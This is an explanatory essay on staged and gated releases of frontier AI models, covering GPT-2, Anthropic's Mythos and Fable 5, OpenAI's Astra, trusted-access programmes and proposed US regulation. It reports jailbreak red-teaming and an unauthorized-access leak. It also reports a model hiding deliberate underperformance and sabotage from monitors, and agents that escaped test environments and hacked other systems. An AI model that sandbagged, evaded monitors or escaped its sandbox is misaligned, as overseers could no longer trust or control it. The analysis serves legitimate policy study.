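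A single launch can limit access for both capacity and safety reasons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra for it after that, until it had enough computing capacity to include it again. Anthropic described this as a rollout in stages, but the stages depended on spare capacity. The launch also had a safety gate, which determined which users could get the model's help with hacking.

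### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI carried out the first well-known staged release of a language model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text for several fluent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

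Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of four partner institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers found the model's text credible. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on extremist writing to see whether it could produce propaganda. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect text from retrained versions of the model.

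Readers in a Cornell study gave text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model.

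Many researchers objected to the delay. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and academics without the money to train such a model could not check OpenAI's claims. Hugh Zhang argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that propagandists could already write their own lies, and that people would learn to distrust generated text as they had learned to distrust altered photographs.

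OpenAI decided when to release GPT-2 and to which groups of users, but it never stated what result would stop the next step. It also could not reverse a step, since each one published weights that anyone could copy. Releasing the model in steps did make each irreversible change smaller, and the last step, in November, added only 0.19 points of credibility to what was already public. The absence of observed misuse is weaker evidence than this small difference, because OpenAI could not see what people did with private copies.

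Withholding the full model was also useful only while OpenAI was ahead of others. It achieved little after August 2019, when two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

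The first users were eleven outside partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

Anthropic made wider release conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these first on a forthcoming Opus model, which would do less damage if the safeguards failed. The company made the decision itself, while discussing the model with US officials. Users reached the model through servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners, so the company could cut off their access.

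During the restricted period, Anthropic learned that finding flaws was no longer the slow part of security work. By June 2, the first partners, numbering about 50, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Someone still had to confirm and report each flaw, then write and distribute a fix. Anthropic began to shift its support towards that work, and many partners used the model to write the fixes.

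Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing these organisations fitted the programme's purpose, since repairing widely used software also protects people who never had access to the model.

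### From Mythos to Fable 5

In the same June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for general release and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Dianne Na Penn, a product leader at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the guardrails.

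Fable 5 runs with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model by collecting its answers. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic had written on June 2 that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. To release Fable 5 quickly, it accepted safeguards that were too broad, which sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, including harmless ones. That was reasonable, because redirecting a student's harmless question gives them a slightly worse answer, while failing to redirect a dangerous one could help an attacker. But Anthropic's April announcement had given no measure of how strong the safeguards had to be, so outsiders cannot tell whether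 the safeguards reached a fixed standard in June or whether the company settled on a standard they could meet.

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, some plainly worded and others disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. By the rule of three, finding no jailbreak in 1,000 hours is also compatible with a success rate as high as about one per 330 hours of similar effort, and attackers can spend far more than 1,000 hours on a public model.

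Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them take so much time and effort to find that it can detect attackers before they use one at scale. For that reason, it began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. Detecting an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests requires looking back at all of them.

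On the same day, Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that lifted the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. From June, then, access differed by which of the model's abilities each user could use, whereas in April people had either had the model or not. Soon afterwards, a US government order made Anthropic suspend both models for a time, which was the first test of withdrawing access after release.

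### What OpenAI required before releasing Astra

Because Astra had met the Critical threshold, OpenAI could release it only once the safeguards covered both misuse by attackers and harmful actions that nobody had requested.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra first had to pass alignment tests that could block its use inside the company. It then went through a period of restricted deployment before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI drew on that period when it built monitoring for customers. Before the public launch, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

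Before the launch, OpenAI's automated red team, which could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms then found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. In prelaunch tests by Irregular, a security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

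Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could hide that it was deliberately doing badly on a test, and it sometimes concealed sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports these results, along with evidence that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules. The results still matter after release because OpenAI relies partly on reading the chain of thought to decide when to pause a customer's task. The monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

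On September 3, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A delay of a few days can reveal a fault that many users run into but is unlikely to reveal a patient attacker's campaign, so this first step was closer to a short delay than a gate. OpenAI was more cautious with the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, which it planned to extend from the first testers to more defenders as it improved its safeguards and its checks on users.

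OpenAI's release decisions could also depend on its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI cited Astra's safeguards, not this exception, to justify releasing that model. But under such an exception, a release by the least careful developer can allow others to consider releasing similarly risky models.

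### Trusted access

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A hospital's security team that finds a possible flaw in its patient database may have to build a working attack to learn whether the flaw is dangerous and to test the repair. Safeguards designed for the public tend to block this work. In August, many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

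Companies usually gate deployment through trusted access, which means checking who the users are and what they do, then relaxing some safeguards for them. OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for security research.

The access tier strongly affects how many requests a model completes. With ordinary safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, it fully completes only 3.5% of a set of more aggressive requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. For that kind of work, OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red, and the model completes 95% of such requests (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

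Anthropic has three tiers, which it introduced on October 6. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
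| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher applying for Defense Access shows a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. A company's in-house red team must provide more, including proof of its security programme, confirmation that someone in authority approves each test in advance, and its members' certificates or published work. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. All tiers prohibit activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

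Vetting takes time and favours established organisations. Demand has pushed reviews for Red Team Access beyond the two-week target. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A talented newcomer working alone cannot apply for that tier. Organisations that Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing in the spring also kept an advantage in the autumn, because Anthropic moved them into Specialized Access. New applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

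Location also affects who gets a model. CX Today reported that some financial institutions in the United Kingdom and elsewhere were frustrated that they could not get Mythos, while the US bank JPMorganChase had been a partner from the first day.

### Leaks from the trusted group

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few people in a private Discord group began using it without permission. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that the group guessed the model's location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but was still using it about two weeks later. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems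 were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A leak does become much more likely as more people have access. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among 50 people is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Among 3,000 people, it is about 95%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but one chat group's access is weak evidence for that.

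The group had gained access to the model, but nothing in these reports suggests that it copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore revoke the access once it learned of the intrusion. That safeguard depends on detecting the intruder, and Anthropic had no report to investigate until the group had had access for days.

Both companies have since made stolen credentials less useful. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, small physical devices that make a stolen password insufficient for logging in. At least every seven days, members of Anthropic's programme must replace the digital keys their software uses to reach the model, and from December 15 even the lowest tier may not use long-lived keys. If an organisation exceeds its limit of users in Red Team or Specialized Access, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within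 the limit.

Another approach is to give people the model's results without access to the model itself. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. Similarly, when OpenAI approves a security firm to use the models it supplies, the firm's access does not extend to its clients.

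This spreads the benefit to many more organisations than a company could vet for direct use of the model. It suits tasks with a predictable product, such as a repair, but is less useful to a researcher who doesn't yet know what to ask for. A list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to a thief, so the results need protection too.

### Publishing the weights

All these measures depend on the developer keeping the weights private. Once the developer publishes them, it can no longer withdraw the model, vet users or monitor use. Only the safeguards built into the model remain, and a skilled user can often remove those with further training.

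Moonshot, a Chinese developer, took material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This safeguard was meant to be harder to remove, because the model would contain less of that information. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the change cancelled about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

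The rest of the gain probably comes from general skill in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot could hardly remove without making the model worse at everything. Someone with the weights could also train the model on attack material from other sources. The filtering may make misuse harder, but the model is still a far more capable hacking tool than the one it replaced.

Moonshot released the model on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. During those twelve days, the company could watch people use the model on servers it controlled. Such a period is a developer's last chance to learn from users while it can still withhold the weights. The delay would have served as a gate only if Moonshot had decided beforehand which findings would keep the weights private.

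Releasing smaller versions first, as was done with GPT-2, is a partial solution. A developer can publish a weaker model and see what people do with it, so that each irreversible step is small. However, the jump from 33% to 81% on Moonshot's test was large.

Published weights have advantages. Researchers can examine the model in ways that no company's interface allows, and a defender in a country or industry that the American companies have not chosen can use it without asking permission. A hospital can run it on its own machines and keep its records private. These benefits are greatest where gated models are hardest to get, so strict gates make published weights more attractive.

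### A head start for whom?

Selective access gives AI developers unusual power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, in a business where the advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure. A security firm with Mythos can find flaws that a competitor without it cannot, and may win the competitor's customers for that reason alone. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, which gives members a reason to avoid disputes with it.

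Developers also have a commercial motive to restrict a model, because doing so advertises how powerful it is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", much as critics had said of OpenAI and GPT-2. Lindner was unsure how much of the danger was real, but other organisations did repair flaws the model had found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 flaws.

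The companies reply that defenders need a head start. If everyone received such a model on the same day, an attacker could use a newly found flaw at once, while a defender would have to write a repair, test it and persuade millions of people to install it. Anthropic estimated in June that many other developers would have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI makes the same case for Daybreak, saying that defenders have less and less time to prepare.

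The argument for a head start is sound, but it supports only certain choices of user. It justifies putting the Linux Foundation first much better than it justifies putting one large bank ahead of another. If the maintainers of a browser or an operating system get the model early, everyone who installs their repairs benefits, including people at excluded companies. A bank that uses the model to secure its own software keeps most of the benefit, so its foreign competitor has a fair complaint.

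The value of a head start also depends on how much people repair during it. The first Glasswing partners found flaws faster than the software's maintainers could deal with them, and many widely used programs depend on volunteers. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and announced $35 million in credits for such work in August. This support probably does more for the public than adding another large company to the list of partners, although credits for using a model don't give volunteers an income.

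In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most 0.2% of that number. A company can choose 200 users by hand and explain each choice, but for hundreds of thousands it needs published criteria, quick decisions and some way to contest a refusal. Anthropic's October tiers provide the criteria and aim for quick decisions in the lowest tier. Rejected applicants may apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind.

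## Who sets the levels and who checks them

Anthropic decides who gets its restricted models, writes the thresholds that determine when a model needs stricter safeguards, tests its models against them and judges the results. In biology, different bodies do these jobs. CDC and NIH write the biosafety levels, a committee at each institution applies them to particular experiments, and federal inspectors check laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms. AI law is beginning to divide the work similarly, but at the end of 2026 the companies still do most of it.

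### How advisory levels gain force

The biosafety manual is not binding by itself, but funding conditions and a separate federal law make its levels enforceable. An institution that accepts NIH money for genetic engineering research must follow the NIH Guidelines as a condition of the grant. If it breaks them, NIH can suspend or end the funding, or require NIH approval in advance for every genetic engineering project at the institution. One careless team can therefore put its colleagues' grants at risk, which gives the whole institution a reason to keep a working biosafety committee.

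The separate law created what is now the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture. It covers a list of organisms and toxins that could severely threaten public health or farming, including anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. Congress began regulating them after an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, bought plague bacteria by mail in 1995. A 1996 law covered only transfers between laboratories. After somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses a listed organism.

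A laboratory that wants to work with Ebola virus must register, whether or not it takes public money. It names a responsible official, lists the rooms and people involved, and submits security, biosafety and emergency plans. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Inspectors examine the laboratory and may return without notice during the registration, which lasts at most three years. Under the regulations, laboratories should consider the CDC and NIH manual when they write the biosafety plan. The manual's advice about air-supplied suits and airlocks thus becomes part of a plan that an inspector can enforce.

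The program can also stop work. In 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, and the university failed to report it. When CDC found out the following year, it suspended all of the university's research on listed organisms. The university later paid a $1 million penalty.

Two weaknesses of the program matter for AI. The program covers only listed organisms, so a dangerous new one may fall outside it until officials add it to the list. CDC and the Department of Agriculture also own laboratories that the program regulates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) that the program was not structurally independent for this reason.

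### The company as author and judge

AI companies write the safety policies they have to follow. These policies resemble the biosafety manual, but they come without grant conditions or inspectors. Each of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, has its own policy. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework.

Anthropic has added some checks on itself. In April 2026, according to its record of the changes, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers the company selects. This makes it harder for Anthropic to choose lenient reviewers, although the company still makes the first selection. In February it also expanded the ways employees can report violations of the policy, and gave them a way to ask informally whether something might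 be a violation.

In its review of the August Risk Report, METR publicly expressed doubts about the threshold for automated research, which gave readers roughly three months' warning before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. But METR could not make Anthropic act on those doubts, whereas a biosafety committee can refuse an experiment.

Government testers have had the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, have tested models by agreement with the companies. They can draw on government knowledge of weapons that no company has. But when the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic got to decide whether that was serious enough to delay the release, and it went ahead.

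### State laws and European powers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

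The law lets each company set its own thresholds and safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to know which rules would work. Companies choose and disclose their practices, and public bodies check the companies' claims. This makes a company's own policy partly enforceable, but a company can comply by following a weak policy.

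SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and death or injury resulting from stolen or altered weights or a loss of control. Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

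New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also followed California's approach.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July would probably not have met most of these conditions. It injured nobody and did nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so a duty to report it under SB 53 would have depended on the clause about deception. NIH's draft biosafety policy has a much lower threshold for reporting, since it also covers equipment failures that released nothing. A June 2026 draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, was closer to the NIH policy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, but it left out deception by the model. A better rule would cover both deception and incidents that cause no harm,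 because regulators can learn about a danger from a harmless escape before anyone is hurt.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

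The Commission may soon use these powers. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can do little about an escape during training, though it can take a finished model off the market.

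### Control of releases in Washington

The US government gained influence over model releases in 2026 without a new law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the change to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws, but Mythos's hacking abilities made them take those concerns seriously.

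In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a developer that has watched a rival have to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks is unlikely to treat a government request as optional.

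Outsiders can't judge whether withdrawing the two models was the right decision, because the government has not published its criteria. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the White House gave a handful of technology companies high-level details of its review framework but kept the specifics from the public. Advocacy groups asked for the specifics in an open letter, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

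The White House's SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors hired by the developers may hesitate to upset them, as accountants sometimes do with their clients. The audits will be more useful if the auditors can examine models still in development and publish their disagreements with the company.

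### A federal hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short paper from November 2026, is the most direct attempt to copy biosafety levels into public policy. It has no named author. A copy is on the Washington Sun's website, but that doesn't establish which organisation or politician, if any, is behind the proposal.

Under the paper's proposal, the government would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires. NIST, the federal standards agency, would write them together with the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

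Besides biosafety levels, the paper takes the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories as a model. These sort nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread. An accident could have significant consequences beyond the site at a Category 1 facility, across the site at a Category 2 facility, and only locally at a Category 3 facility. For most facilities, officials can assign a category by comparing the amount of each radioactive material in the building with a published limit.

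Nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI. Regulators can count the computing operations that went into a model, as SB 53 does, but models with the same count can differ greatly in what they can do. The paper also does not address the difference between risk groups and biosafety levels. With a single federal number for each model, agencies could require the same safeguards for a vetted hospital as for the anonymous public, unless they also considered how people would use the model.

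The second part of the proposal is stronger. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as examiners already do at banks and nuclear sites, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a model was being built but stay out of content moderation and business decisions. An examiner at OpenAI in June could have asked why agents with administrator rights over the package server were still running. The paper does not specify whether an examiner could order the company to stop them.

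Its penalties apply more narrowly than its scale, covering only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. A contractor doing that work could face civil liability for knowingly concealing serious risks or recklessly ignoring warning signs. The paper argues that legal protections written for traditional weapons makers can shield AI companies even from responsibility for risks they should have foreseen.

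China's authorities have also started to grade AI risks. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, has an appendix of grading principles. Research institutes and companies helped write the framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator.

### Who could stop a release

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ over who tests a model and what happens if the government does nothing.

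| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who may stop a release | If the government takes no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, by blocking a dangerous model | The release can go ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | The release has to wait |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | The release can go ahead if the model meets federal standards |

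FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. It grew out of the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version with four colleagues on July 23. That was seven weeks after the larger draft appeared (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). Under the July version, the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and each very large developer would have to retain one and show it unredacted material (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted 30 days could cost up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53.

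The July version would also have let the department suspend a model's development or deployment, and it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. It has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

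Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the European rules on modified crops, under which a developer needs the authority's consent before a release. A licence puts the burden on the developer to satisfy the regulator, whereas a power to block requires officials to notice the danger and act in time, possibly against a company that knows far more about the model than they do. However, a company would not need a release licence for a model it keeps to itself, such as the research model that did most of the damage in July.

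The SAFE AI Act would cover that gap, because its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a specified degree of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

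They consider SAFE the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Maloy is SAFE's only Republican backer. The current Congress ends in early January, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### The dispute over binding rules

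The best argument for a binding rule is competition. Anthropic weakened its commitments partly because it feared pausing alone, and a rule that applies to every developer removes much of that risk, at least within the country that adopts it. A company also can't rewrite a binding rule, as Anthropic rewrote its own policy.

In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations urged the Senate to have the government set mandatory standards and to require independent audits. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how far it goes. Some companies also support government testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for it to be mandatory before the most advanced models are released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before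 deployment. This support weakens the claim that mandatory testing would be unworkable for the industry. It doesn't prove the rules are well designed, because large companies can afford rules that might burden a smaller rival.

Critics reply that the tests are not ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a policy blueprint, finds no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement or even help with cyberattacks and weapons. A compulsory test that measures the wrong thing could block a harmless model or give a dangerous one official approval. This is a serious argument against fixed pass marks, and it makes the hazard scale's six-month timetable look optimistic. The lack of reliable tests matters much less for rules on reporting incidents, protecting weights or admitting inspectors, which don't depend on measuring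 accurately what a model can do.

Lawmakers can also divide the testing by expertise. Under principles that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October, NIST would set standards, and both the government and outside groups would test models continuously. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape.

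A government that can block a model can also misuse that power. It might punish a company whose executives criticise the president, or rush through a model from a political ally. The export-control order in June shows that officials can already act against a release without a new law from Congress, so this risk already exists. A statute could reduce it by requiring written criteria, published reasons and a prompt appeal to a court, but a vague licensing power without these safeguards would increase it.

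Secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. Test questions do need to be secret, because a developer could train a model on published ones, and a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might itself help someone build one. These reasons do not justify hiding who makes the decision, what standard they apply or how a company can challenge it. NIH similarly has biosafety committees publish their minutes with sensitive material removed.

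Delay depends partly on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement for CAISI to test models before release would be only as effective as the agency's capacity allows. It counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released a major model every two months, CAISI would have 30 to review in a year. If each review took 30 days, it would need to run about two and a half at once on average. If it could run only two at once, it would finish about 24 a year, and its backlog would grow by about six models annually. It would then have to delay releases or shorten the tests.

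Hiring enough people will be hard because governments and companies recruit from the same small pool. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Another member of the writing group now works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

Delaying a model's release keeps it from hospitals that want to use it to repair their software, and foreign competitors may not wait. But reviews need time to be useful. Reviewers can find an obvious jailbreak quickly, but they can seldom settle in a short review whether a model gives substantial help with laboratory work. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reports that a former OpenAI safety lead wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

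State laws complicate the choice. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal law should replace it. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) also argues that Congress rather than the states should take the lead, because AI is now central to national security and foreign relations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

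One national standard would be simpler for developers, but a new federal regulator would need time to hire staff and write standards. If Congress overrode state laws immediately, developers would have few enforceable duties for as long as 18 months under a timetable like SAFE's. Bullock supported a federal safety law but judged the Great American AI Act harmful on balance as written, because it overrode so much state law.

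## What laboratories, medicine, software and vehicles show about testing in stages

The bills before Congress assume that matching safeguards to the hazard and finishing tests before wide use prevent harm. AI companies have worked this way for only about three years, so much of the evidence must come from other fields. Laboratories have used graded levels of containment for decades, drug companies test medicines in phases, and software companies try updates on a few users first. Two other uses of AI, reading mammograms and driving taxis, have also gone through careful testing or gradual expansion. The evidence from laboratories is the weakest of these, although it should matter most for a comparison with biosafety.

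### Laboratory infections and escapes

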